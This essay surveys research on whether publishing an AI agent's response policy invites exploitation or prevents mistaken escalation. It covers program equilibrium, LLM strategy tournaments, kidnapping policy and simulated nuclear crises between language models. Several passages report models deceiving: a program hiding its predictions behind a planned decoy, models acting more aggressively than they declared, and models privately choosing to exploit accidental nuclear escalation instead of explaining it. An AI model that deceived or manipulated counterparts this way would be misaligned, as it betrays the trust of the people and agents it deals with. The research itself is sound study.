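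DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side's program read the other's before disclosing anything. Country 2's program could reveal Country 2's strength only to a program that cannot attack the weak point and that will give a strong opponent 0.7. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. If Country 1 submits any other program, Country 2's program punishes Country 1 and discloses nothing, because some punishments work only while Country 1 lacks the information. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, earlier proposals in which programs disclosed unconditionally left the punishing side open to exploitation.

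DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others punished it. Each program might wait to see what the other will disclose. The theorem avoids this circularity by having each side check for one particular program, which makes the arrangement as fragile as CliqueBot. They also construct more flexible programs that achieve nearly the same result. They wrote in 2023 that existing systems had no such abilities, and the scheme works only if each side can verify the other's program.

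A manufacturer could use conditional disclosure to prove that its suspension system works. An inspection might also reveal a machine that the system cannot lock, so the manufacturer would let a supplier's agent inspect the system only if the agent's code prevents it from using that knowledge.

An informed party can do worse when it has evidence to show than when it has none. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds this in some equilibria of games in which the informed party would rather not reveal everything. A contractor, for example, would rather not reveal its true costs, because a buyer who learned them would pay no more than those costs.

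Earlier work tried to inform allies and mislead opponents with the same behaviour. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) describe four packages, two at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck that has to deliver two of them. An ally can look up which factory each package came from, while an opponent cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from A, the ally knows which two it is carrying, but the opponent still has six possible pairs to consider. The method requires knowing what each observer can perceive, and it fails if they perceive the same things. Everyone can read a published policy, so a manufacturer that wanted this effect would have to give trusted suppliers something extra, such as access to its audit records.

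### Misleading with true statements

A player can manipulate a cautious counterpart by choosing which truths to tell. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, model a player, A, who judges each option by the worst outcome that is still possible. A goes left or right, and B then chooses between two outcomes. Going left gives A either 0 or 2, and going right gives A either 1 or 3. A goes right because the worst case there is better. B then picks the outcome it prefers, which gives A 3 and B 2.

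Now suppose B truthfully reveals that, on the left, it would choose the outcome worth 2 to A. A's worst case on the left rises to 2, compared with 1 on the right, so A goes left. A gets 2 instead of 3, and B gets 3 instead of 2.

B needs few disclosures to do this even in a long game. If each player makes ten choices between two options, the game has more than a million possible endings. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that B needs at most ten true statements to bring about any ending that disclosure can produce. Disclosure can't produce some endings, because it changes A's choice only if it rules out the outcome that kept A from choosing differently.

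A manufacturer could manipulate a cautious supplier in the same way. It might publish a fairly lenient rule for disputes that go to its own arbitrator and say nothing about disputes that go to court, where it would have paid the supplier more to settle. The supplier would assume the worst about court and avoid it. Publishing the whole rule prevents this. If B had also revealed its choice on the right, A would have seen a payoff of 3 there and gone right. A designer who withholds part of the rule can therefore mislead counterparts even if everything the designer publishes is true.

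Selective disclosure can also hurt the party that does the selecting. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who publicly commits to one test but can privately run others and reveal only the results it likes. If the sender could gain by choosing among extra results, and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender cannot do as well as it would if it could commit fully. Similarly, if a manufacturer publishes one favourable review of its audit lottery, suppliers may suspect that it commissioned other reviews and withheld them.

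### Doubts about the draw

Suppliers have reason to distrust a lottery, because a supplier chosen for an audit has only the manufacturer's word that the choice was random. If the agent randomly audits one overdraft in four, a supplier with four overdrafts has about a 5% chance of being audited three or more times. Among 20 such suppliers, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will be audited that often. That supplier will think the manufacturer is singling it out, and its agent may respond as it would to a deliberate attack. The supplier might be right, since a secret draw would let the manufacturer pick on a supplier it disliked. Airport police can ignore this objection because they don't have to prove to someone caught with a bomb that the checkpoint was random, but a manufacturer wants to keep trading with the supplier it has audited.

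DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players without a trusted third party can all use the same "natural" source of randomness. For instance, the two firms could agree that the last digits of a public weather reading, taken after the month's log closes, will decide whether an audit takes place. Nobody could know the result while the supplier's agent was deciding how much to use, and both firms could check it afterwards. This works for audits because the agent can examine a log after the event, but not for patrols, because someone has to draw up the roster before an attack and would need to prove later that nobody had changed it. The manufacturer doesn't need a random draw where a proportionate charge would be enough.

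## Do counterparts exploit a policy they know?

A supplier's agent that can read the manufacturer's policy can work out which behaviour would benefit it most. Critics of publication see this as a drawback of publishing any policy, and the Strategic Advisory Group accordingly advised the United States not to say which acts it would tolerate. Supporters blame the policy rather than its publication. They accept that counterparts will exploit a rule that is too soft or too rigid, but expect a good rule to leave counterparts no better option than behaving well.

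Counterparts will exploit every kind of known policy if the critics are right, but only some kinds if the supporters are. Two experiments with language models and several decades of kidnappings provide evidence, though none of it cleanly compares a published policy with the same policy kept secret.

### Nine published strategies

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament among nine strategies, each a short text in plain English that every player could read. In each round, one player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The recipient has no move, but the dictator's choice may depend on the recipient's text, which shows what the recipient would do if the roles were reversed. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and applied the dictator's strategy. Each strategy played against all nine,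 including a copy of itself, in both roles.

The payoff from an amount *v* is ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Sharing gives each player ln 31, or about 3.43. Taking gives the dictator ln 61, or about 4.11, and the recipient nothing. A dictator who shares therefore gives up about 0.68, and the recipient gains about five times as much.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Shares with | Receives shares from | Shares with, but gets nothing from | Score |
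|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | Nobody | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from any that are generous to them | 3 | 7 | Nobody | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat a strategy that always shares | 5 | 7 | Nobody | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with other reciprocators | 7 | 7 | Chivalry | 56.298 |
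| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | Coalition | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other strategy would share with one another | 8 | 7 | Coalition | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Share if the other strategy's choice depends on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | Coalition, Chivalry | 52.864 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 48.076 |
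| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | Nobody | 40.432 |

Generous scored about 11 points less than Mirror. Its one extra share, to Selfish, lowered its score by only 0.68. It lost the other 10.3 because Conditional cooperator, Intelligence and the coalition share with Mirror but take from Generous after reading its text. Compared with Mirror, Selfish saved 5.42 points by never sharing, but lost seven shares worth 24.04 because only Generous shared with it.

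Publishing an unconditional concession invited exploitation here, but publishing Mirror's rule did not. Every strategy that received a share from Mirror also shared with Mirror. Sharing is worthwhile in this game only because the strategies are public. If nobody could read them, a dictator would gain 0.68 by taking every time, and no later dictator could penalize that player for it.

But some conditional strategies were exploited too. The coalition took from Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, although all three shared with it. Anti-exploiter, for example, checks whether the other text seems cooperative. The coalition passes because it shares with some cooperators, and Anti-exploiter doesn't check how the coalition would treat Anti-exploiter itself. Apart from Selfish, which never shares, only three strategies were never exploited, and they finished in the top three places.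 They are also the only strategies that are not "weakly dominated", meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

### Two rules that punish each other

The strategies Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they take from each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports exploiters. Chivalry takes from the coalition because it treats the coalition as the coalition would treat Generous. The coalition counts any strategy that won't share with it as selfish, so it takes from Chivalry. Each has read the other's rule correctly, but over their two rounds they earn 8.22 between them instead of 13.74, a loss of 40%.

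Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. With strong selection, about 80% of them ended with equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous. In the rest, Chivalry was common and Generous survived with a share of about 17%. Whether an unconditional concession survives can therefore depend on how third parties treat those who exploit it. Total welfare differs by only 0.3% between the two outcomes, yet the coalition and Chivalry lose 40% of their joint payoff over that difference.

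### How far to trust the tournament

Two other language models judged the same 81 decisions as Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. A safety filter blocked eight of Fable's rounds, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged those instead. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter counts as a supporter of exploiters.

High agreement does not make the readings correct, since the models may share a bias. When Mirror meets its own copy, "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with the text. Claude chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies are cooperative by nature. If it had chosen taking in that one match, Mirror would have scored 56.30 and fallen behind both the coalition and Chivalry. Two DupocBots do not need such a favorable reading, because they reach cooperation by proof.

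The ranking also depends on the mix of agents in the hand-picked pool. The coalition earns 0.68 more than Mirror from each copy of Generous, so one extra copy would have put the coalition first. With 28 extra copies, even Selfish would have beaten Mirror. An agent has less reason to reciprocate when it trades mostly with agents like Generous.

Strategies in the tournament could only share or take everything, not steal small amounts, so it can't show what happens just below a threshold. It also assumes that half the endowment is worth more than half as much as the whole. Glass found that the selfish strategy takes over when it is worth less than half as much, and a firm that values its 60th hour of computing as much as its first is exactly at that cutoff. Finally, the tournament is the work of a single author, and its rules guaranteed that every strategy would follow its published text.

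### Programs written to beat a known opponent

The judge in that tournament applied fixed texts, and no player revised its strategy after finding a weakness in another's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let language models make such revisions. They first tested whether models could read strategic code, using 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategy's name was hidden and 84% when every name in the code was gibberish. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. Newer models may well do better.

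In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote all the programs. It played under three sets of instructions: maximise your score, do so cooperatively without deceiving anyone, or deceive the opponent where that helps. At each of the ten stages in a run, each player saw its opponent's previous program and the history of results, then wrote a new program. The new programs played ten rounds, during which each could read the other's current code. There were ten runs for each pairing of instructions, in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid.

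Every type of player did best against the cooperative players, so there was some exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe it as moderate, and the deceptive players did not score much higher than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs and found the most attempts at exploitation among the deceptive players, while the cooperative players relied mainly on countermeasures. These labels describe what a program seemed designed to do, not whether it succeeded. GPT-4o's input also included each player's private plan, which the opponent did not see.

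The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage, but the models kept studying their opponents between games. GPT-4o judged that about 90% of the strategies in stages two to ten reacted to the opponent's previous program.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Knowing that rule gives an exploiter very little. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an opponent that always cooperates earns 30 and one that always defects earns 14. The most an opponent can earn is 32, by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which requires knowing when the game will end.

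Predictability hurt programs more in the coin game. A player earns a point for any coin, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour also costs the opponent two points. In one run, a deceptive player noted that its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule with no randomness and did not react to its rival's actual decision logic. The player planned to predict the opponent's next step, reach contested coins first, and hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but left out the decoy. Because both sides could see the board, publishing a fixed rule revealed a program's next move to its opponent.

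Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if higher scorers became more common. They found that readable code did not guarantee that honest players would prevail. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 was told to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Over ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This shows that the model could write conditional cooperators that work without identical code, but it had been told to aim for cooperation, and nobody was trying to exploit the programs.

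### Declared refusals to pay ransom

Governments that refuse to pay ransom hope that kidnappers will learn of the policy and choose other victims. The general American policy began as President Nixon's answer to a question from reporters in March 1973, when the group Black September was holding two American diplomats in Khartoum. Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers killed both diplomats and a Belgian official.

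Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, found little sign that the policy reduced kidnappings. A database of terrorist incidents records 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s. These numbers are small and spread over many countries, and nobody knows how many kidnappings there would have been without the policy.

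Kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it or may not care. They had some reason not to believe it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. Other governments released prisoners in exchange for Americans, and companies and families paid ransoms without American interference. Although the declared policy was clear, kidnappers could not be sure what to expect, so the American record is a poor test of a policy that counterparts both know and believe.

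New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) compared countries using data on 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. The United States and Britain, which refuse to pay, had 225 and 137 hostages, while Italy had 148 and France had 143. The report found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. These totals are weak evidence because they partly reflect how many people from each country live or work in dangerous places. Kidnappers also often seize whoever is available without checking nationality.

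Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, a statistical study of shifts in the kidnapping rate across three groups of countries that conceded more or less often. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

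The two findings may be compatible, because Brandt and colleagues measured the effect of concessions that kidnappers won, while New America compared countries by their policies. When a government makes a concession, kidnappers learn something about how it is likely to respond, whatever policy it has declared. Brandt and colleagues' estimates could still be too high if some groups were growing stronger for other reasons, which would help them both win concessions and kidnap more people.

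Brazil is a case of kidnappers learning that a government will concede. In September 1969, the government freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. It conceded again in February 1970 for a Japanese consul general, freed 40 prisoners for the German ambassador that June, and freed 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized in December 1970. Jenkins thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he admits to being on "soft ground".

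Argentina's government refused to concede, and the guerrillas turned to companies. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Similarly, a dishonest supplier might leave a manufacturer with a firm, published policy alone and cheat a more lenient customer instead. This protects the manufacturer but does not reduce the total amount of cheating.

#### Turning a refusal to the kidnappers' advantage

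Kidnappers can also exploit a policy of refusing demands. According to Jenkins, terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. An automatic suspension clause has the same weakness. A supplier that wanted to escape an unprofitable contract could overdraw by 51 hours, wait for the manufacturer's agent to suspend it, and then claim the manufacturer had ended the partnership.

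Refusing to pay ransom harms hostages when it fails to deter kidnappers. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans, according to New America. Ransom policy may not explain the whole gap, since these groups were at war with the United States and Britain and had other reasons to kill their citizens.

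The most useful evidence on penalties comes from kidnappings inside the United States, which are rare even though families routinely pay ransom, often with help from the FBI. Jenkins attributes this rarity to the high chance of arrest, conviction and severe punishment, and concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. A known willingness to pay is therefore not enough to invite exploitation if a penalty usually follows. These cases compare likely penalties with unlikely ones, so they do not show whether a penalty of a given likelihood deters better when criminals know the odds or when they have to guess.

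### What a conditional policy can repair

Making a policy conditional fixes unconditional concession more directly than it fixes the other weaknesses that publication exposes. Generous lost shares because its text committed it to treating everybody the same, and kidnappers in Brazil could see that taking another hostage would probably free more prisoners. Mirror, a conditional policy, withheld its share from the one strategy that would have taken from it. The condition has to concern how the counterpart treats the agent itself, because Anti-exploiter tested for general good character and this let the coalition take from it.

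A conditional policy can still tolerate small thefts, as the 50-hour suspension clause does. The manufacturer could also count the supplier's past overdrafts and cap the total at 100 hours a year. A supplier taking 49 hours a month would then pass the cap in its third month. This would cut the possible theft from 588 hours a year to 100 and still excuse an occasional crash. Keeping the limit secret offers less protection if counterparts can learn it from experience, as opponents learned to exploit one model's passivity in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*.

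Conditional policies are most vulnerable to misreading a situation. Unlike a program that always cooperates, one that cooperates only with cooperators has to test its opponent, and a counterpart that knows the test can prepare for it. In their instructions to DeepSeek-V3, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggested counting how often "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. An exploiter that knew this could fill its code with the word "cooperate" where it doesn't affect what the program does.

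Honest agents also lose when others misread them. In Glass's game, a cooperative recipient loses 3.43 when the dictator mistakes it for an exploiter, while a dictator that wrongly shares loses 0.68. An honest supplier therefore has good reason to make its policy easy to read, even if it would prefer to keep part of that policy private.

When the manufacturer cannot prove that a supplier will cooperate, as DupocBot does, it can base its response on the hours in the usage log, which the supplier cannot change by rewording its policy. The manufacturer would still have to decide whether a crash report was genuine, which is a reason to keep some of its checks private.

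## Does uncertainty about the response cause mistaken escalation?

Publishing a policy can prevent conflicts caused by misreading the policy, but it does less to prevent those caused by misreading an act or an intention. If a manufacturer's log wrongly shows an overdraft, the manufacturer's agent will suspend an innocent supplier even if the manufacturer has stated the rule clearly.

Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from simulated conflicts between language models. The models often misread one another, but rarely because someone had chosen to hide a policy.

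### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, simulated crises in a tournament of 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The models led rival nuclear-armed states and chose each turn from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1000, with the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

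Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, declared its intended action and chose an action. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's declaration until the turn was over. A declaration therefore couldn't warn or reassure the opponent about the move it described, and served mainly as a record of honesty. The models could see which of their opponent's actions over the last five turns had matched its declarations. If an opponent had taken a nuclear action that went far beyond its declaration, a reminder stayed in view for longer, losing about 15% of its weight each turn.

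| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the declaration | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions more aggressive than declared | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Opponents rated its declarations highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its declarations not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

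Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but only 27% of the time between 200 and 500 on Payne's scale. In nearly all the mismatches in that range, Claude acted more aggressively than it had declared. Its opponents could see these mismatches and still failed to adapt. A counterpart with a good record of an agent's behaviour can still misread the agent if it treats honesty over small matters as evidence of honesty over large ones.

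Threats seldom made opponents back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. For actions that reached the level of nuclear use, the figure was 18%. The 268 actions include strikes as well as warnings, so these percentages don't measure the effect of threats alone.

### A predictable model and an erratic one

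In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 declared restraint and then showed it. Its opponents correctly concluded that they could escalate safely, and GPT-5.2 lost every such game against another model. The opponents exploited a known disposition rather than misreading it.

The other models misread GPT-5.2 when the game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most aggressive action per game had a median score of 175, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, which is above a threat to destroy major cities. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it did. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes, which the simulation's accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. (In a few of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chooses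 all-out war itself, but the main text repeatedly attributes it to the accident.) In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Gemini erred because it relied on a long and accurate record of GPT-5.2's behavior. GPT-5.2 had no policy, hidden or published, for what it would do when time ran out, only a disposition that the earlier turns had not revealed. A declared policy that covered deadlines might have warned Gemini, provided it matched what GPT-5.2 would do. A manufacturer should therefore say whether its agent behaves differently in the last week of a contract, because a supplier who has watched the agent forgive overdrafts for a year will otherwise expect it to forgive the next one.

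Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. Its opponents found it hard to predict, but it won only four of its 12 games against other models, the fewest of the three. It also made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a game. The briefing for that game said that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. That put the chance of a first strike far above the 20% at which Agent B pre-empts in the worked example. Because the expectation of a strike came from the briefing, the game is weak evidence about the effect of an opponent's vagueness.

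The instructions also described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable, which may have encouraged some of the erratic play. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever state they led.

Gemini overestimated aggression by an average of 55 points on the scale, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 points, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out. If uncertainty generally made language models assume the worst, all three should have overestimated it. Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but these models do not share that tendency.

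### Accidents that only one side knows about

The simulation also included misread acts. Whenever a state took a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the state that had the accident knew it was accidental. At a 10% chance per turn, ten such turns would produce at least one accident about 65% of the time. In the simulation, 86% of the games had at least one.

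A model could explain the accident in its next public statement, but in several passages of private reasoning that Payne quotes, the models preferred to exploit it. Claude reasoned that its opponent might see the accident as part of a calculated plan, and that this would give cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment. Gemini decided to use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. An opponent would have had good reason to doubt an explanation anyway, since a state that had escalated on purpose could give the same one.

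The supplier's agent is in the same position after a crashed job, and publishing the manufacturer's policy does not make the agent's explanation easier to believe.

### What the scoring rewarded

Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. In one deadline scenario, each leader was also told that defeat would mean the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to those statements as much as to the deadline.

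The scoring makes it even harder to learn about uncertainty from these games. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A state that held back therefore lost territory automatically, even if its opponent understood it perfectly. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules favoured using one. Several briefings also warned that a leader who backed down would lose allies or invite further challenges.

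No model chose any of the eight available concessions in the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. The lack of concessions may reflect the game's rules more than any general unwillingness of language models to compromise. Another reason for caution is a 2024 study, cited by Payne, in which Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

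His most striking claim about credibility, that conflict can speed up when both sides believe each other's threats, has a similar weakness. He draws it from a game in which two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible reached the nuclear level by turn four and finished by turn seven. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also found each other highly credible played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played one game, in different scenarios, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from credibility, the model or the briefing.

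### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a simpler experiment without the escalation ladder and the territorial scoring. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and second best if both stayed peaceful. Mutual attack was worse, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst.

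In the baseline condition, two agents played without seeing each other's messages or knowing how many rounds there would be. Each of the other conditions changed one feature. All games stopped after ten rounds, but only agents in the last condition knew that.

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks in the first round | Games with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
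| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 7 |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 51 |
| Known length of ten rounds | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |

The 65% rate of conflict is the baseline figure. By coincidence, 65% is also the share of known-length games in which both agents attacked.

Conflict was a third lower in games with messages, but it is doubtful that the messages achieved this by reassuring the agents. Agents could read a message only in the following round, and 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first round, before anyone had read anything. The whole difference of 18 games arose in that round. Among the games that got past it, peace held in 28 of 29 without messages and in 46 of 47 with them, so there was almost no conflict left for the messages to prevent.

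Chupilkin attributes the effect to signalling and reciprocity, and the agents mention both in their later reasoning. In the first round, however, it is more likely that the agents expected to be able to talk later, or that instructions mentioning a public channel made the game look more cooperative. The effect also varied by model. Conflict fell by nine games out of 20 for GPT-5 Mini and by eight for Gemini, but by only one for GPT-5. Sonnet never attacked in either condition, so it had no conflicts to reduce.

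Messages did not reduce attacks on peaceful opponents. One agent attacked while the other did nothing in 25 baseline games and 27 games with messages, but mutual attacks fell from 27 to seven. This shift is partly because there were fewer attackers, so each was less likely to face another. Still, if fear caused the one-sided attacks, those were the mistaken ones, and messages did not reduce mistaken escalation.

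It is hard to say whether the attacks came from fear. GPT-5 wrote in one game that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is a reason a fearful agent would give. But attacking a peaceful opponent also brings the best payoff, so a greedy agent would make the same choice. If two greedy agents understand each other and still fight, their conflict is not mistaken escalation.

The other two conditions complicate the idea that certainty brings peace. Agents who knew there would be ten rounds were more certain about the game than the baseline agents but fought more, and every game ended in an attack. They often reasoned backward from the last round, when an attacker has no future peace to lose. Adding a third agent also made conflict more likely, perhaps because each agent then had two others to worry about. If each of those two has an independent 30% chance of attacking, the chance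 that at least one does is 51%. A purchasing agent with dozens of suppliers has the same problem on a larger scale.

In some games, GPT-5 tried to remove the fear of surprise attacks by proposing a declared policy that an agent planning to attack should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" a round in advance. The policy was not binding, and an agent that really meant to attack would have done better not to announce it.

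### An experiment that would isolate ambiguity

Neither experiment compares a published response policy with a hidden one. In Chupilkin's game, the first attack ends the game and no agent can retaliate, so agents can be uncertain only about a first strike, not about the response to one. In the nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was predictable and Gemini was not, but they differed in many other ways, and neither could publish a rule that it then had to follow.

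A proper test would give one agent a fixed program for responding to provocation and run it in two conditions. In the first, the counterpart reads the program and knows that the agent cannot depart from it. In the second, the counterpart knows only that the agent may respond. Accidents would happen at the same rate in both. Researchers could then count how often the counterpart attacked out of fear and how often an accident grew into a longer conflict.

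The published program has to be binding. If the agent could ignore it, counterparts might behave the same way in both conditions because they did not believe what they read, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that ambiguity is harmless. The researchers would also need to test both strict and lenient programs, because whether hiding a threshold helps depends on how strict the counterpart guesses it to be.

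Glass's tournament had the first condition but not the second. A test would also need many games. Even with 80 games in each condition, Chupilkin's estimate of a 22.5-point fall in conflict has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

### When the culprit is uncertain

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers through a connection in Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Even if Iraq's leaders had known the American policy on cyberattacks word for word, the United States could still have retaliated against them for an intrusion they had not committed.

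Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modeled this problem for states, though they note that the model also fits polluters and criminal suspects. At most one of several potential attackers gets the chance to strike a defender. The defender then sees evidence that may produce a false alarm, miss a real attack, or implicate the wrong attacker. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked.

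If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues describe them as hiding behind the aggressive one. American officials accused Russian military intelligence of something similar at the 2018 Winter Olympics, when it allegedly routed a cyberattack through North Korean addresses. If one supplier on a shared machine is notorious, the others could likewise attack with less risk of being blamed.

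Detecting more attacks can lead to more attacks if the new detections are hard to attribute. In one of their examples, a defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of the first attacker's strikes, but it can attribute the ones it detects with enough confidence to retaliate. The first attacker strikes in 80% of its opportunities and the second in 50%. The defender then learns to detect every strike by the first attacker, but a third of them now look like the second attacker's work. It can no longer be sure enough about either attacker, so it never retaliates, and both attack at every opportunity.

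Their main result about commitment is that when a defender can bind itself in advance to a response for each kind of evidence, every attacker attacks no more often, and usually less, than if the defender decided afterwards. For each attacker, there is some evidence after which the defender retaliates at least as often as it would without commitment. But the best policy does not increase retaliation after every kind of evidence. When attackers hold back, a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms, so the defender may do better to respond to those less often.

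In both versions of the model, the attackers correctly anticipate how the defender will respond. The result therefore supports binding a manufacturer's agent to a rule that suppliers know, but it cannot show what would happen if the manufacturer kept the rule secret.

### A clear rule and a faulty log

One of the paper's examples has a single attacker and applies easily to the quota dispute. Suppose the log raises an alarm in three-quarters of the months when the supplier deliberately overdraws and, because of recording errors, in a quarter of the months when it does not. The supplier gains 1 by overdrawing and loses 3 if it is suspended. The manufacturer gains as much by suspending a guilty supplier as it loses by suspending an innocent one, so it is willing to suspend only if at least half of all alarms are genuine.

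If the manufacturer decides after seeing the log, the supplier overdraws in one month in four. If it overdrew less often, most alarms would be false and the manufacturer would stop suspending. The manufacturer suspends after two alarms in three. Overdrawing then raises the supplier's chance of suspension by a third, and the expected loss from this exactly equals the gain of 1 from overdrawing.

Suppose the manufacturer publishes a binding rule that its agent will suspend access after slightly more than two-thirds of alarms, chosen at random. Overdrawing then loses the supplier money on average, so the supplier stops.

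| | Manufacturer decides afterwards | Manufacturer publishes a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate overdrafts | 25% of months | None |
| Suspensions of a guilty supplier | 12.5% of months | None |
| Suspensions of an innocent supplier | 12.5% of months | About 17% of months |

The rule deters overdrawing and reduces the total number of suspensions, but every remaining suspension is a mistake, and there are more mistakes than before. The manufacturer knows that every alarm must be false, but its agent has to keep suspending the supplier because the supplier would otherwise start overdrawing again.

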